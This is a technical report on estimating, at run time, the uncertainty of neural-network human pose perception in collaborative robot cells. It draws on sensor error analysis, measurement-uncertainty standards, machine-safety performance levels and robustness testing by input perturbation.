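# Run-time uncertainty estimation for neural network perception in human-robot collaboration

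## What a collaborative robot must know about the people near it

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot work in a shared space at the same time, with no fence between them. The robot is usually a jointed arm that fetches, holds or hands over parts, while the person does the jobs that need dexterity and judgement. Even a light arm can injure somebody if it moves fast enough, so its controller has to slow or stop it before it hits anyone. To do this, the controller most needs to know the distance between the arm and the person and how fast that distance is shrinking. Baek (2024) explains in *Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity-based Optimization Methods for Robot Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, that if the measured closing speed is too low, the estimated risk is also too low, so the arm keeps its speed and the person may be severely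 injured.

Factories have long relied on a cruder check that stops the robot whenever anything is inside the danger zone, which works but is wasteful. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* that such systems treat every object in the zone as a human, and model the human as a cylinder with the span of outstretched arms. A worker who reaches for a screw at the edge of the bench stops the robot, as does one who leans into its path. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) still regard separation and speed limits as essential in industry, but warn that a robot that can only avoid people may stop too often for anyone to really work with it.

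Locating a person more precisely, for example by their joint positions, lets a robot arm keep working while a hand rests nearby, provided the positions are right. The usual tool is a perception network, a neural network that turns sensor data into a description of the scene. Nobody can directly check the positions while the robot is running, so researchers are interested in run-time uncertainty estimation, which computes during operation how far the network's output may be off.

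### The example work cell

The running example in this report is a work cell where a robot arm on a bench moves parts from a tray to a fixture while a worker across from it fits screws. A stereo camera above them, with two lenses a fixed distance apart, delivers 25 pairs of images a second. A perception network marks 13 of the worker's joints in each image. The two lenses view each joint from slightly different directions, so triangulation can convert the two marks into a position in the room. A controller compares these positions with the arm's planned path and slows or stops the arm when the path comes too close to the worker.

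Thumm and colleagues use a neural network to locate a person's joints in camera images and pass the results to a controller called SARA shield. At every control step, SARA shield adds a braking manoeuvre to the next piece of planned motion and checks whether the arm could touch the person at any point along the way. The arm executes the new plan only if it passes this check. Otherwise, it continues on the last plan that passed, which ends in a full stop. The team tested the system on a Franka Emika arm, using a single depth-sensing camera instead of a stereo pair, and in every instance they tested, the arm stopped before the operator could reach it.

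The full computation took a median of 66 milliseconds, so even a perfect joint position is out of date when it reaches the controller. The safety standard ISO 13855 assumes that a human body part moves at 2 metres per second, and at that speed a hand covers 13 cm in 66 milliseconds. Thumm and colleagues also forecast the worker's motion up to 0.4 seconds ahead, because the check has to cover the time until the robot arm has stopped.

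Overestimating the distance between a worker and the robot arm is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the network places the worker's wrist 10 cm too close to the arm, the arm slows down unnecessarily and the factory loses a few seconds. If it places the wrist 10 cm too far away, the arm may keep moving too fast to stop in time.

### A scanner has a data sheet, a network does not

A safety laser scanner usually does the cruder job of watching a zone. It sweeps a pulsed laser beam around the room, measures the distance to whatever reflects it, and triggers a stop when something enters a field the engineer has drawn. The data sheet for one current model, SICK's *MICS3-CBAZ40EN1* (2026), lists a protective field of up to 4 m, a response time of 95 milliseconds and a "protective field supplement" of 65 mm.

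The 65 mm is the interesting entry. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015), a leaflet from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that a laser scanner is at bottom a distance-measuring instrument and that its distances carry an error. Reflectivity, distance to the object, temperature and ageing parts all influence it. The maker rolls these influences into one supplement, and the user adds it to the safe distance. An engineer who has worked out that the field must reach 1.00 m sets it to 1.065 m and is done. (In practice, DGUV found, users often ignore the supplement. But at least there is a number to ignore.)

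The perception network usually has no such number. Baek notes that data sheets normally give the uncertainty of technical tools, but that components with neural networks may lack one. SICK can specify its scanner for temperatures of −10 to +50 °C and ambient light up to 40,000 lux, which anyone can check with a thermometer and a light meter. The equivalent conditions for a network would include clothing, posture, shadows, glare from the workpiece, and how much of the worker the arm hides, and it is hard to see how anyone could list them all.

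Developers do publish test accuracy, the network's average performance on images held back from training. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, explain why that average does not carry over to a working robot. Developers typically split one large dataset into training and test sets, so both come from the same distribution, but the robot's surroundings may come from a different one. Once the lighting changes or unfamiliar objects appear, test accuracy no longer meaningfully predicts how the network will perform.

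Even where the surroundings match, an average can mask occasional large errors. Thumm and colleagues measured a mean error of about 55 mm per joint for the forecasts of their full pipeline on Human3.6M, a standard dataset of recorded human motion. If the error were 55 mm in every frame, the controller could allow for it by adding a margin. But the mean would be the same if 99 frames in 100 were off by about 45 mm and the hundredth by a metre. At 25 frames a second, the worker's position would then be a metre out every four seconds. The reported mean also comes from recordings of only one person, because the team followed common practice with this dataset and set aside a single subject for testing.

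The controller needs to estimate how reliable the network's output is for the current frame, without a true answer to compare against, since nobody labels images while the robot works. Rahman and colleagues warn that networks often give wrong outputs with high confidence on unfamiliar data, so the network's own confidence score can be misleading. Their survey also covers monitors that learn from past failures and monitors that check for contradictions between successive frames or between sensors. Each of these produces an uncertainty signal, a number computed during operation that should rise when the network's output is less reliable. A high value can then trigger a stop or a hand-over to a simpler and safer system.

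### Error, uncertainty, and the usual split in two

Error and uncertainty are different, though everyday speech mixes them up. Error is the difference between a reported value and the true one. If the network puts the wrist 1.20 m from the arm's base and a tape measure gives 1.16 m, the error is 4 cm and can be corrected. Without such a reference measurement, the error is unknown, and we can only estimate the uncertainty. Baek, following metrology (the science of measurement), defines uncertainty as a range of values that the true one could take, usually with a probability distribution over the range and a confidence level, such as 1.20 m ± 6 cm with 95% confidence. Uncertainty never reaches zero in a real system, because instruments have limits and surroundings fluctuate.

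Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew the exact distribution of outputs for each input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned about that distribution, and it should shrink as the training data grow. In the cell, a wrist hidden behind the gripper causes aleatoric uncertainty, because the image does not show where the wrist is. A worker in a rain cape causes epistemic uncertainty if the training images showed only people in T-shirts. The distinction seems useful for deciding what to buy, because it suggests that more training images would solve the problem with the cape but that nothing would solve the problem with the wrist.

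Another camera on the far side of the bench would reduce this supposedly irreducible uncertainty. Baek's main objection is that which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on the inputs and the class of models the engineer chose. The argument goes back to *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), which works through a case of two classes that overlap when the model has only one feature. Adding a second feature can separate the classes, which lowers the aleatoric uncertainty. But the model then has to fit a higher-dimensional space, which takes more data, so the epistemic uncertainty rises. Both amounts depend on the inputs, the outputs, the class of models and the probability distribution over inputs and outputs, and uncertainty shifts between the two kinds when these change.

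*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two terms are used inconsistently because the distinction itself is too simple for machine learning. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that aleatoric and reducible epistemic uncertainty do not cover every case. It constructs an example of uncertainty that is not aleatoric and that no amount of data from normal operation can reduce, though a single observation of a different kind removes it completely. A rough workshop analogue is a camera bracket that somebody may have mounted one notch too low. A million more frames from the same camera might never reveal the error, but measuring the bracket's height with a ruler would.

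That is probably not enough reason to discard the split entirely, because the camera, the network and the task stay fixed in a finished cell, so the terms do have a meaning there. Thumm and colleagues build on an aleatoric estimate, a spread that their network outputs for each joint along with its position. They wanted regions that miss the true joint at most once in 10,000 cases, but regions taken directly from the network's spread missed 68 times as often. The rate fell to 1.6 in 10,000 only after the team rescaled the spread against recorded errors. The practical half of Baek's complaint is therefore the stronger one. The two uncertainties have no absolute scale, so an engineer cannot add them to a scanner's 65 mm without adjusting them first.

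### Robustness as the alternative

Baek instead builds on robustness, meaning how far a network's output moves when its input changes slightly. The system makes copies of the current pair of images with small alterations, called input perturbations: one copy has some noise, one is slightly darker, and one is shifted by a pixel. It then runs the network again on every copy. If the estimated wrist position stays within 1 cm throughout, the output is robust at this frame. If it jumps by 30 cm, the output depends on details that should not matter, and the robot arm should slow down.

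The procedure needs no true joint positions, and it applies to the current frame. Its result closely resembles a measurement uncertainty, which is also a spread around a reported value, and Baek uses this similarity to connect the network to the sensors. Her experiments on this point may not carry over fully to joint positions, because they use image classifiers, whose output either changes or stays the same, while a joint position can drift by any amount. The formal definitions therefore differ in whether they require an unchanged output or only a limited change, and in whether that requirement must hold always or with a chosen probability.

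The signal can also miss errors that the network makes consistently. If the network mistakes a jacket on a hook for the worker, it will probably do the same in every slightly altered copy, and the measured movement will be close to zero. Only experiments can show whether the signal rises when the network is wrong.

### How rare a dangerous failure has to be

If the signal is good and the controller reacts to it, machine safety engineers judge whether the cell is safe enough in failures per hour. They first define a safety function, such as "stop the arm before it touches the worker". A dangerous failure is one that can leave this function unable to do its job, and PFH_D is the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, shortens the symbol to PFH and calls it an average frequency, but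 according to DGUV's *Vierte Ausgabe der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), nothing technical changes.

The standard grades safety functions into five performance levels, from PL a to PL e, the strictest. According to Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025) in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, the level a function needs depends on whether the injury would heal or be permanent, whether the person is in the danger zone often and for long (for instance, more than once every 15 minutes), and whether the person could still get out of the way, say because the machine moves slowly. In the example cell, the worker is there all day and a fast arm could do lasting harm, so the required level is high. Collaborative robots commonly aim for PL d, which spans a PFH_D from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ per hour. That range corresponds to one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous operation at the lenient end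 and one in more than 1,100 years at the strict end.

These figures are far from the accuracies that people quote for neural networks. Thumm and colleagues assume one safety check every 4 milliseconds in their evaluation, or 900,000 checks an hour. A limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour therefore allows about one dangerous check in a trillion. A network that is right 99.99% of the time has an error rate about eight orders of magnitude higher. Most wrong joint positions are harmless because the worker is nowhere near the arm's path at that moment, which greatly narrows the gap.

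The level depends not only on PFH_D but also on the structure of the hardware, how well the system detects its own faults, and precautions against design errors. SICK, for example, rates its scanner PL d, even though the listed PFH_D of 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ per hour falls in the range of PL e. DGUV points out that the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI, so the builder of the example cell cannot simply use its software chapter as a checklist.

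For such a cell, the work runs in this order:

1. Measure how far the camera's readings lie from the true positions, and state a bound together with the probability that it holds.
2. Disturb the network's input and record how far the joints move.
3. Where a sample of disturbances is too weak as evidence, compute a bound on the network's output that comes with a guarantee.
4. Combine the sensor error and the network's movement into one uncertainty for the distance between arm and worker.
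5. Check against recordings with known joint positions that the signal really does rise when the network is wrong.
6. Turn the uncertainty into a speed for the arm and a distance to keep.
7. Show that dangerous failures of the whole cell are rare enough for the performance level it needs.

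## Measuring the error of the sensors

A stereo camera gives a slightly different position in every frame, even for a screw lying still on the bench. Before an engineer can tell how much of an error comes from the network, they have to know how much comes from the camera. The usual rules for stating this are in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data: Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2008), known as the GUM. A joint committee of international measurement and standards organisations publishes it for use from the shop floor to fundamental research. The GUM expresses the uncertainty of a measured value as a standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty. An engineer can obtain this from repeated readings (Type A) or from prior knowledge (Type B).

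### Repeated readings and data sheets

For a Type A evaluation, suppose the engineer screws a marker to the bench 2 m from the camera and records its depth n times. The best estimate of the depth is the mean of the readings, q̄. The single readings qₖ scatter around it with a standard deviation of

s = √( Σ(qₖ − q̄)² / (n − 1) )

and the standard uncertainty of the mean is

u(q̄) = s / √n

If 100 readings have a standard deviation of s = 10 mm, their mean has a standard uncertainty of 1 mm, because the high and low readings largely cancel.

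A controller that tracks a moving hand cannot use the 1 mm uncertainty of the averaged readings, because the camera gets only one reading of each position. One reading has a standard uncertainty of 10 mm, so using 1 mm would understate the uncertainty by a factor of ten.

Dividing by √n also assumes that the readings vary independently, and JCGM warns that the formula may not suit readings whose variations are correlated in time. At 25 frames a second, 100 readings take four seconds. The lighting and the temperature of the lenses hardly change in that time, so averaging those readings may reduce the uncertainty no more than averaging far fewer independent ones. Even with independent readings, s is an estimate, with a relative uncertainty of about 24% after ten readings and 10% after fifty.

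A Type B evaluation draws on other information, such as data sheets, calibration certificates, handbooks and experience with similar instruments. JCGM gives the example of a one-kilogram steel mass whose certificate lists an uncertainty of 240 µg at three standard deviations. Dividing by three gives a standard uncertainty of 80 µg. A Type B evaluation can be as reliable as an experiment, especially when the experiment consists of only a few readings. The engineer must avoid counting an effect twice. If the scatter in the marker readings already includes image noise, the engineer should not add the noise figure from the data sheet.

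### What "± 30 mm" can mean

Data sheets often give an error as plus or minus some number without explaining what the number means. It could mean at least three things: a standard deviation, an interval with a stated confidence, or a bound that the error never exceeds. JCGM gives the conversions.

| Meaning of "± 30 mm" | Standard uncertainty | Readings outside ± 30 mm |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 30 mm | about 32% |
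| Interval with 95% confidence | 30 / 1.96 = 15.3 mm | 5% |
| Interval with 99% confidence | 30 / 2.58 = 11.6 mm | 1% |
| Hard bound | 30 / √3 = 17.3 mm | none |

The first three rows assume a normal distribution. The last row assumes that every error within the bound is equally likely, which is JCGM's default when nothing else is known.

The right-hand column matters most for the example cell. The camera delivers 90,000 pairs of images an hour, so a 95% interval leaves about 4,500 readings an hour outside it. For health and safety uses, JCGM describes an expanded uncertainty, the standard uncertainty multiplied by a factor that is usually between 2 and 3. Even a factor of 3 leaves about 240 readings an hour outside. An engineer could choose a larger factor, but the result would then depend on the far tail of the distribution, where a few hundred readings provide almost no data.

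A hard bound on the error removes the need to model the tail of its distribution, as long as somebody can justify the bound. *Interval-based Uncertainty Bounding for Terrestrial Laser Scanning Observations* (Naeimaei and Schön, 2025) uses intervals to bound the errors of the scanners that surveyors use to check bridges, dams and tunnels for deformation. In a camera, rounding to the nearest whole pixel adds an error of at most half a pixel. That bound covers only the rounding, not the error from software matching the wrong two points.

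### How half a pixel becomes 28 mm

The disparity is the difference, in pixels, between the wrist's positions in the two images, and it shrinks as the wrist moves away from the camera. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the baseline (the distance between the lenses) and d the disparity, the depth is Z = fB/d. For a focal length of 600 pixels, a baseline of 0.12 m and a wrist 2 m away, the disparity is 36 pixels.

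A small disparity error Δd produces a depth error that *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (2026) gives as

ΔZ = Z²Δd / (fB)

In the example cell this comes to 2² × 1 / (600 × 0.12) = 0.0556 m, so one pixel of disparity error causes a depth error of 55.6 mm, and half a pixel causes 27.8 mm. If the half pixel is a hard bound from rounding, the standard uncertainty is 27.8/√3, or 16 mm. The depth error grows with the square of the distance, so the same half pixel causes an error of 7 mm at 1 m and 111 mm at 4 m, and a depth error means little unless the distance is also given.

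The formula is an approximation for small disparity errors. Larger errors distort the depth more when the disparity is too small than when it is too big. A disparity 5 pixels too big makes the wrist appear 24 cm too near the camera, while one 5 pixels too small makes it appear 32 cm too far away. Because the camera in the example cell hangs overhead, the second error makes the wrist appear too low, and the controller would overestimate the gap between the hand and a robot arm passing above it.

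Sideways errors are much smaller. An error of half a pixel at 2 m shifts the estimated wrist position sideways by only 1.7 mm, so the region where the wrist may be is long and thin and points at the camera. An overhead camera therefore measures the gap between hand and gripper well when the gripper is beside the hand, but badly when it is above. The best camera position depends partly on the direction from which the arm approaches.

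Camera makers provide some Type B values for the disparity error. Teledyne Vision Solutions' *How is depth determined from a disparity image?* suggests 0.2 pixels as a rule of thumb, which would be 11 mm in the example cell. It adds that the error can depend on the texture of the image. A plain white sleeve, for example, has little texture for the software to match. The same company's *Stereo Accuracy and Error Modeling* lists 0.05 pixels as typical for a low-resolution setup with enhanced processing, and separately lists a calibration error of 0.04 pixels, which determines the sideways accuracy. The rule of thumb does not specify whether 0.2 pixels is a standard deviation or a limit, so the cautious choice is to treat it as a standard deviation.

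Some cameras estimate their error for every frame. Basler's *General information on 3D data* describes an error image and a confidence image that come with each disparity image, at the same resolution and frame rate. These would show a problem with the white sleeve as it occurs, but they cover only the camera's own matching. In the example cell, the disparity of a wrist is calculated from two marks that the network places, one in each image, and these can be off by several pixels. If both marks are off by 3 pixels in the same direction, the depth is still right, but the estimated wrist position is off by 10 mm sideways. If only one mark is off by 3 pixels, the depth is off by about 17 cm.

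### Components with no data sheet

Some components come with no error figure, and repeated readings cannot supply one for a worker who keeps moving. *Uncertainty Estimation for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration using Conservation Measures* (Baek, Ledermann and Kröger, 2022) proposes estimating the error from something known to stay constant. For example, if the sensor readings show a bolted-down box moving by 4 mm, those 4 mm must be measurement error. The method needs no reference instrument and can run while the robot works.

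Baek sets out the steps in her thesis:

1. Write down a conservation equation, which states what stays constant. For a static object, the change of its position over time is zero.
2. Record the quantity under unchanging conditions. Baek takes the statistical uncertainty as 1/√N for N recordings, so 100 recordings leave 10% and 10,000 leave 1%. At 25 frames a second, 10,000 recordings take just under seven minutes.
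3. Calculate the violation of the equation in every frame and store it.
4. Bootstrap the stored violations, which means drawing a new set of the same size from them at random, with repeats allowed, and taking its mean. Baek does this 10,000 times. The centre of the resulting means is the uncertainty of the component, and their spread gives a confidence interval.
5. Test whether the violations depend on other quantities, such as the lighting.

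The violations should go in as absolute amounts, because the signed movements of a static box average out to nearly nothing.

The bootstrap adds no new data, and the spread of its 10,000 means indicates only how precisely the recording determines the average violation. Successive frames also resemble one another, so an ordinary bootstrap, which treats them as independent, probably gives too narrow an interval. The controller needs to know how large the error can be in a single frame. An engineer could take a bound for that directly from the stored violations, for instance the value that 99% of them stay below.

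Baek checked the method on a SICK S3000, a safety laser scanner with a known specification. From 100 recordings of static obstacles, she obtained an uncertainty of 3.8 mm at a range of 4 m, or 0.095%, with 95% confidence. She quotes the manufacturer's figure as 0.091%. The two figures differ by about 4%, which is well within the sampling error expected from 100 recordings.

This is a good result for a method that uses no knowledge of lasers, though it is only one comparison on one instrument. It also shows that a still scene reveals little of a sensor's total error. The 65 mm supplement for SICK's current scanner is about 17 times as large. The scanner models differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the influences the supplement covers hardly vary over 100 recordings of the same obstacles.

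### Limb lengths as the constant

People move, so a fixed position cannot serve as a reference for checking how well a system tracks them. Baek's human-robot experiment instead used the lengths of the worker's body parts, which stay constant. For example, the length of the forearm is fixed, so if the distance between the estimated elbow and wrist positions changes, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong.

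A UR10e, an industrial arm mounted on a table, moved back and forth between two boxes of assorted objects while a person reached in to empty them. Intel RealSense D435 depth cameras filmed the person at 30 frames a second, and OpenPose, a neural network for human pose estimation, located 25 of the person's joints. The system calculated the distance from the end of the robot arm to the nearest of these joints. Baek treated the robot arm's position as exact, took the camera's uncertainty from its data sheet, and estimated the uncertainty of the person's joints from changes in limb length, again with 10,000 bootstrap samples. The run lasted six minutes, or 10,800 frames.

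The average uncertainty, including the camera's contribution, was 4.2% for the collarbones, 15.7% for the arms, 20.2% for the spine and 23.6% for the thighs. If these are percentages of the segment's length, as the conservation equation suggests, the uncertainty is about 4 cm for a 25 cm forearm and more than 9 cm for a 40 cm thigh. The table may have partly hidden the thighs from the cameras, which would explain their higher uncertainty.

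These figures are more useful than a single accuracy for the whole body, because they indicate which joints to trust. They are not a test of safety, however. Baek set out to see whether the system could detect that the person had come too close, but the results list only the uncertainties and not how many close approaches it caught or missed. (Turning such an uncertainty into a safety limit is a separate step, which comes later.)

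The camera's share also looks too small. Baek uses 0.091% here and 0.02% in another experiment with the same camera model, both times citing the data sheet. Even the larger value is only 1.8 mm at 2 m. In the example cell, an error that small would require a disparity error of 0.03 pixels, which is less than the best case from Teledyne Vision Solutions. A larger camera error would hardly change the result when joint errors are several centimetres, but it would matter in a cell with a more accurate network.

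### Errors that leave the constant intact

The method's biggest gap is that it cannot detect a constant offset, such as the one from the misplaced camera bracket mentioned earlier. The offset causes no apparent movement, so the conservation equation holds perfectly and the estimated uncertainty is close to zero. The GUM has the same limit. According to JCGM, an unrecognised systematic effect cannot be included in the uncertainty, although it still contributes to the error. The remedy is to measure a few positions in the cell with an independent instrument and compare them with the camera's measurements.

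Checking limb lengths also misses other errors. If the network shifts the whole skeleton 20 cm away from the arm, all the lengths stay the same. If it gets the elbow right and puts the wrist at the correct distance but in the wrong direction, a wrist on a 25 cm forearm can be up to 50 cm off without violating the length check. An error in the calibrated baseline makes all lengths too long or too short by the same percentage, so they still look constant. Measuring the worker's forearm once with a tape would catch the wrong baseline, but not the shifted skeleton or the misdirected wrist.

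The method can also report an error where there is none. The spine bends, so the distance from neck to hips shortens when the worker leans over a box. Some of the 20.2% may therefore come from the worker's movement rather than from network error. Forearms and thighs are safer choices because each contains a rigid bone.

### From a still object to a moving hand

A marker on the bench is one of the easiest things for a camera to measure because it stays in view, under the same light, and does not blur. A hand near a robot arm can move out of view, pass through different light, and blur, so the engineer has to look for several kinds of error separately.

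Measured positions can drift as a camera warms up and its mount sags. Comparing the measured position in each frame with the marker's surveyed position detects this drift, and the marker can stay on the bench permanently. Comparing successive frames cannot detect it, because a drift of 10 mm over an hour changes the position by only about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre per frame, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

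Baek requires constant lighting within each recording, so an uncertainty measured under ceiling lamps applies only to that lighting. A cell with a window needs separate recordings for morning sun, dusk and other lighting conditions that occur during the year. Baek also switched an external light on a tracked marker to create sudden changes, but notes that the true uncertainty they caused was unknown. The experiment could therefore show whether the system reacted, but not whether the reaction was large enough.

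When the gripper hides the wrist from one camera, the network may still guess the wrist's position. The error can then jump by tens of centimetres in one frame, rather than scattering slightly more widely than usual. Recordings of a fully visible marker will not contain such jumps, however many are made, so the recordings should include scenes staged so that the arm blocks the view.

**Time stamps.** A time stamp that is wrong by 10 milliseconds misplaces a hand moving at 2 m/s by 20 mm. In a stereo camera, a smaller timing difference between the two lenses can cause a larger error. If the right lens takes its picture one millisecond after the left while the hand moves at 2 m/s along the line between them, the hand travels only 2 mm, but the disparity changes by 0.6 pixels and the measured depth by 33 mm. This error is larger than the half-pixel error above, and it is zero when the object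 is static.

Thumm and colleagues avoid part of this problem by calibrating on recordings of people in motion, but this requires a motion-capture system or something similar to supply the true positions, and few factories have one. For measuring the sensor's error alone, the robot arm already in the cell is a cheaper moving reference, because its position can be calculated from its joints. Baek fixed a printed marker to the end of a UR10e, tracked it with a camera, and compared the result with the position from the arm's controller, using 900 frames at each of three speeds. The discrepancy between her calculated uncertainty and the reference value rose from 9.05% at the lowest speed to 11.03% at the highest, and the tracking failed altogether when the arm moved too fast.

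An engineer can use the same setup to find a constant offset, since the arm's position does not come from the camera. The engineer can also detect a late time stamp, because the marker then appears to lag behind the arm and the error changes sign when the arm reverses. However, a printed marker is much easier to find than a wrist in a sleeve, so the test measures the camera's error but not the network's.

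## Estimating robustness by perturbing the input

Once the camera's error has been measured, the engineer can compare the network's outputs for slightly altered copies of a frame. To quantify the network's sensitivity, the engineer must first decide which alterations count as small and how much the output may change.

### Local robustness

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, define local robustness for a single input x₀:

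for all x: if ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ δ, then f(x₀) = f(x)

Here f is the network, ‖x₀ − x‖ is the distance between two images, and δ is the perturbation radius, the largest input change considered. If distance means the largest change in any one pixel and δ is 2 grey levels, the output has to stay the same whenever no pixel becomes more than 2 levels brighter or darker. A 640 × 480 grey image has 307,200 pixels with five allowed values each, so the number of images to check has more than 214,000 digits.

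*Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues) defines robustness only for images that the network classifies correctly. A robot cannot check that condition while it is running. It can only compare the network's outputs for the perturbed copies with the output for the unaltered frame, so a wrong output that never changes counts as robust.

The condition f(x₀) = f(x) suits a classifier, whose output is a label such as "hand in the tray" or "tray clear". It is useless for joint positions, because almost any noise shifts the estimated position of a wrist by a fraction of a millimetre. For positions, the condition needs a tolerance t and becomes ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ t. In the example cell, t might be 10 mm.

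### Probabilistic robustness

Mangal and colleagues find local robustness too strong because a single image within the radius can violate it, even if no real camera would produce that image. They also find it too weak because it covers only the inputs selected for checking. Global robustness requires the same at every possible input, which is impractical for a classifier. Small steps of size δ connect any two images, so if the label never changed within a step, every image would have the same label.

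Their alternative is probabilistic robustness:

Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

Both x and x′ are drawn at random from D, the distribution of inputs that the network receives in use. If they lie within δ of each other, the probability that their outputs differ by at most k times the difference between the inputs must be at least 1 − ε. The factor k is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on the ratio of output change to input change.

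Suppose the distance between two images is the root-mean-square change per pixel, and k is 5 mm per grey level. The estimated wrist positions may then differ by up to 10 mm for images 2 grey levels apart, but by only 2.5 mm for images half a level apart. A network that reports joints in whole pixels can fail the second test because one pixel corresponds to 3.3 mm at a distance of 2 m, although a jump of that size is harmless. For a robot, a fixed tolerance t is often more practical than a ratio.

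The probability in the original definition is taken over pairs of real inputs. In the example cell, D would cover everything the camera might see over months of work. If workers in rain capes appear in only 0.5% of the close pairs, the network could be erratic on all of those pairs and still satisfy the definition with ε = 1%. That may be acceptable when an engineer compares two networks, but the controller has to decide about the frame it has just received.

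A run-time estimate therefore fixes x at the current frame x₀ and draws only x′. Since the camera supplied just one frame, the other has to be artificial, and the engineer has to choose a distribution Q for it:

Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ t ) ≥ 1 − ε, with x′ drawn from Q

This run-time ε describes one frame and one choice of perturbations, so a value of 1% does not mean the same thing as it does under Mangal and colleagues' definition. Averaging the run-time values over many frames would give their quantity only if Q resembles the differences between real images.

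Baek avoids artificial copies in her experiment on classifying pictures of handwritten digits and traffic signs. A camera on a moving robot arm films the pictures at 30 frames a second, so the noise and blur are real, and the program compares each frame with a stored reference image. However, the method needs a reference image of the same scene, and none exists for a worker who has just reached into the tray.

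### The sampling algorithm

For the example cell, the computer would go through these steps at every frame:

1. Take the current pair of images, run the network, and store its output as the reference.
2. Draw n random perturbations from Q and apply each one to the pair.
3. Run the n altered pairs through the network as one batch, so that the graphics processor works on them in parallel.
4. If a perturbation moved the image, move the output back by the same amount.
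5. Match the people in each copy with the people in the reference.
6. For a classifier, count the copies whose label differs from the reference. For joints, triangulate each copy and measure how far every joint lies from its reference position.
7. Pass the share of changed labels, or the spread of each joint, to the controller.

With a stereo camera, step 2 should add separate noise to each image, because each lens has its own sensor. A knock on the bracket, however, moves both images together. If the program shifts one image by a pixel and does not shift the marks back in step 4, the disparity is wrong by a pixel and the wrist appears 56 mm too near or too far, no matter how stable the network is.

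Step 5, the matching, matters a great deal. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) pairs a detector's boxes around cars and trucks one to one across nine altered copies of an image, then measures how well they overlap. Differences in this score between two detectors had a rank correlation of 0.81 with differences in their accuracy. Average overlap without the pairing had a correlation of 0.01. In the cell, a program that skipped the matching might compare one worker's wrist with a colleague's and report a jump of a metre.

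If the network detects nobody in a perturbed copy of a frame, there are no joints to compare. Dropping such copies could make the worst frames look the most stable. Manoharan and colleagues give two copies a score of zero when none of their bounding boxes match, and the program should likewise count a lost joint as a violation.

### What to record for labels and for positions

For a classifier, the natural measure is the share of perturbed copies whose label changes. This gives little warning because it stays at zero until some copy crosses the boundary between two labels. Mangal and colleagues point out that most classifiers also produce a vector of scores, one per label, from a final softmax layer. These scores vary continuously. If the score for "tray clear" falls from 0.98 to 0.55 when the image gets slightly darker, the label has not changed, but the drop is a good reason for the controller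 to slow the arm.

Joint positions move in every copy, so there is always something to measure. The simplest summary is the standard deviation of the copies around their own mean, but this misses any shift that all the copies share. Suppose the network places the wrist 30 cm further left in every copy than in the unaltered frame. The standard deviation is tiny, even though the controller is about to use a position 30 cm away from all the others. Measuring the distance from that reference position instead reveals the difference.

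An engineer may prefer a limit that holds for most copies. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) defines such a limit for networks with numerical outputs. The limit is the smallest θ such that the mean squared error stays below θ with probability at least 1 − α when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the inputs. The same definition can be applied to a single frame by replacing the mean squared error with the movement of a joint. With α = 5%, the joint would then move less than θ in at least 95% of the copies.

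The largest movement among the copies can also be used to bound the movement of most other copies. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses an old result about tolerance limits to calculate how many random samples are enough for their extremes to enclose a chosen fraction of all possible outcomes. The result holds whatever the shape of the distribution. For a single upper limit, the largest of n values covers at least a fraction R with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. So if the wrist moves by at most 14 mm in 299 copies, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of all copies from Q would stay within 14 mm.

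### Choosing the kind of perturbation

The copies should resemble images that could occur in this cell. As an example of changes that researchers regard as mild, Manoharan and colleagues multiply the brightness by 0.9 to 1.1, shift it by up to 10 in either direction, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.01, and blur over 3 or 5 pixels. If the noise refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is 1.3 to 2.6 grey levels out of 255.

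Pixel noise is the easiest perturbation to justify, because the engineer can measure it by filming a still scene and comparing successive frames. It is probably also the least informative, since every training image already contained some.

Blur matters more when people move. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 10 mm during a 5 ms exposure, which smears it over 3 pixels at a distance of 2 m. The perturbed copies can only add blur, so if the current frame is already badly smeared, they cannot show what the network would have output for a sharp one.

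Perturbing exposure is similarly one-sided. If glare from a workpiece has turned the pixels showing a hand fully white, darkening the copy makes them an even grey but does not restore the lost detail. A range of ±10% also covers only small fluctuations in the ceiling lamps, whereas sunlight through a window can easily double the brightness.

When the perturbation is a small camera motion, the program must undo the motion in the output, as in step 4. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a paper on outlining blood vessels in medical images, writes this as τ⁻¹ ∘ f ∘ τ, which means transforming the image with τ, running the network f, and then reversing the transformation. It uses the unaltered image, two flips and three rotations by multiples of 90°, because these only rearrange pixels. A shift by half a pixel or a rotation by one degree requires interpolating between pixels, which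 blurs the image slightly, so the result reflects both the motion and the blur.

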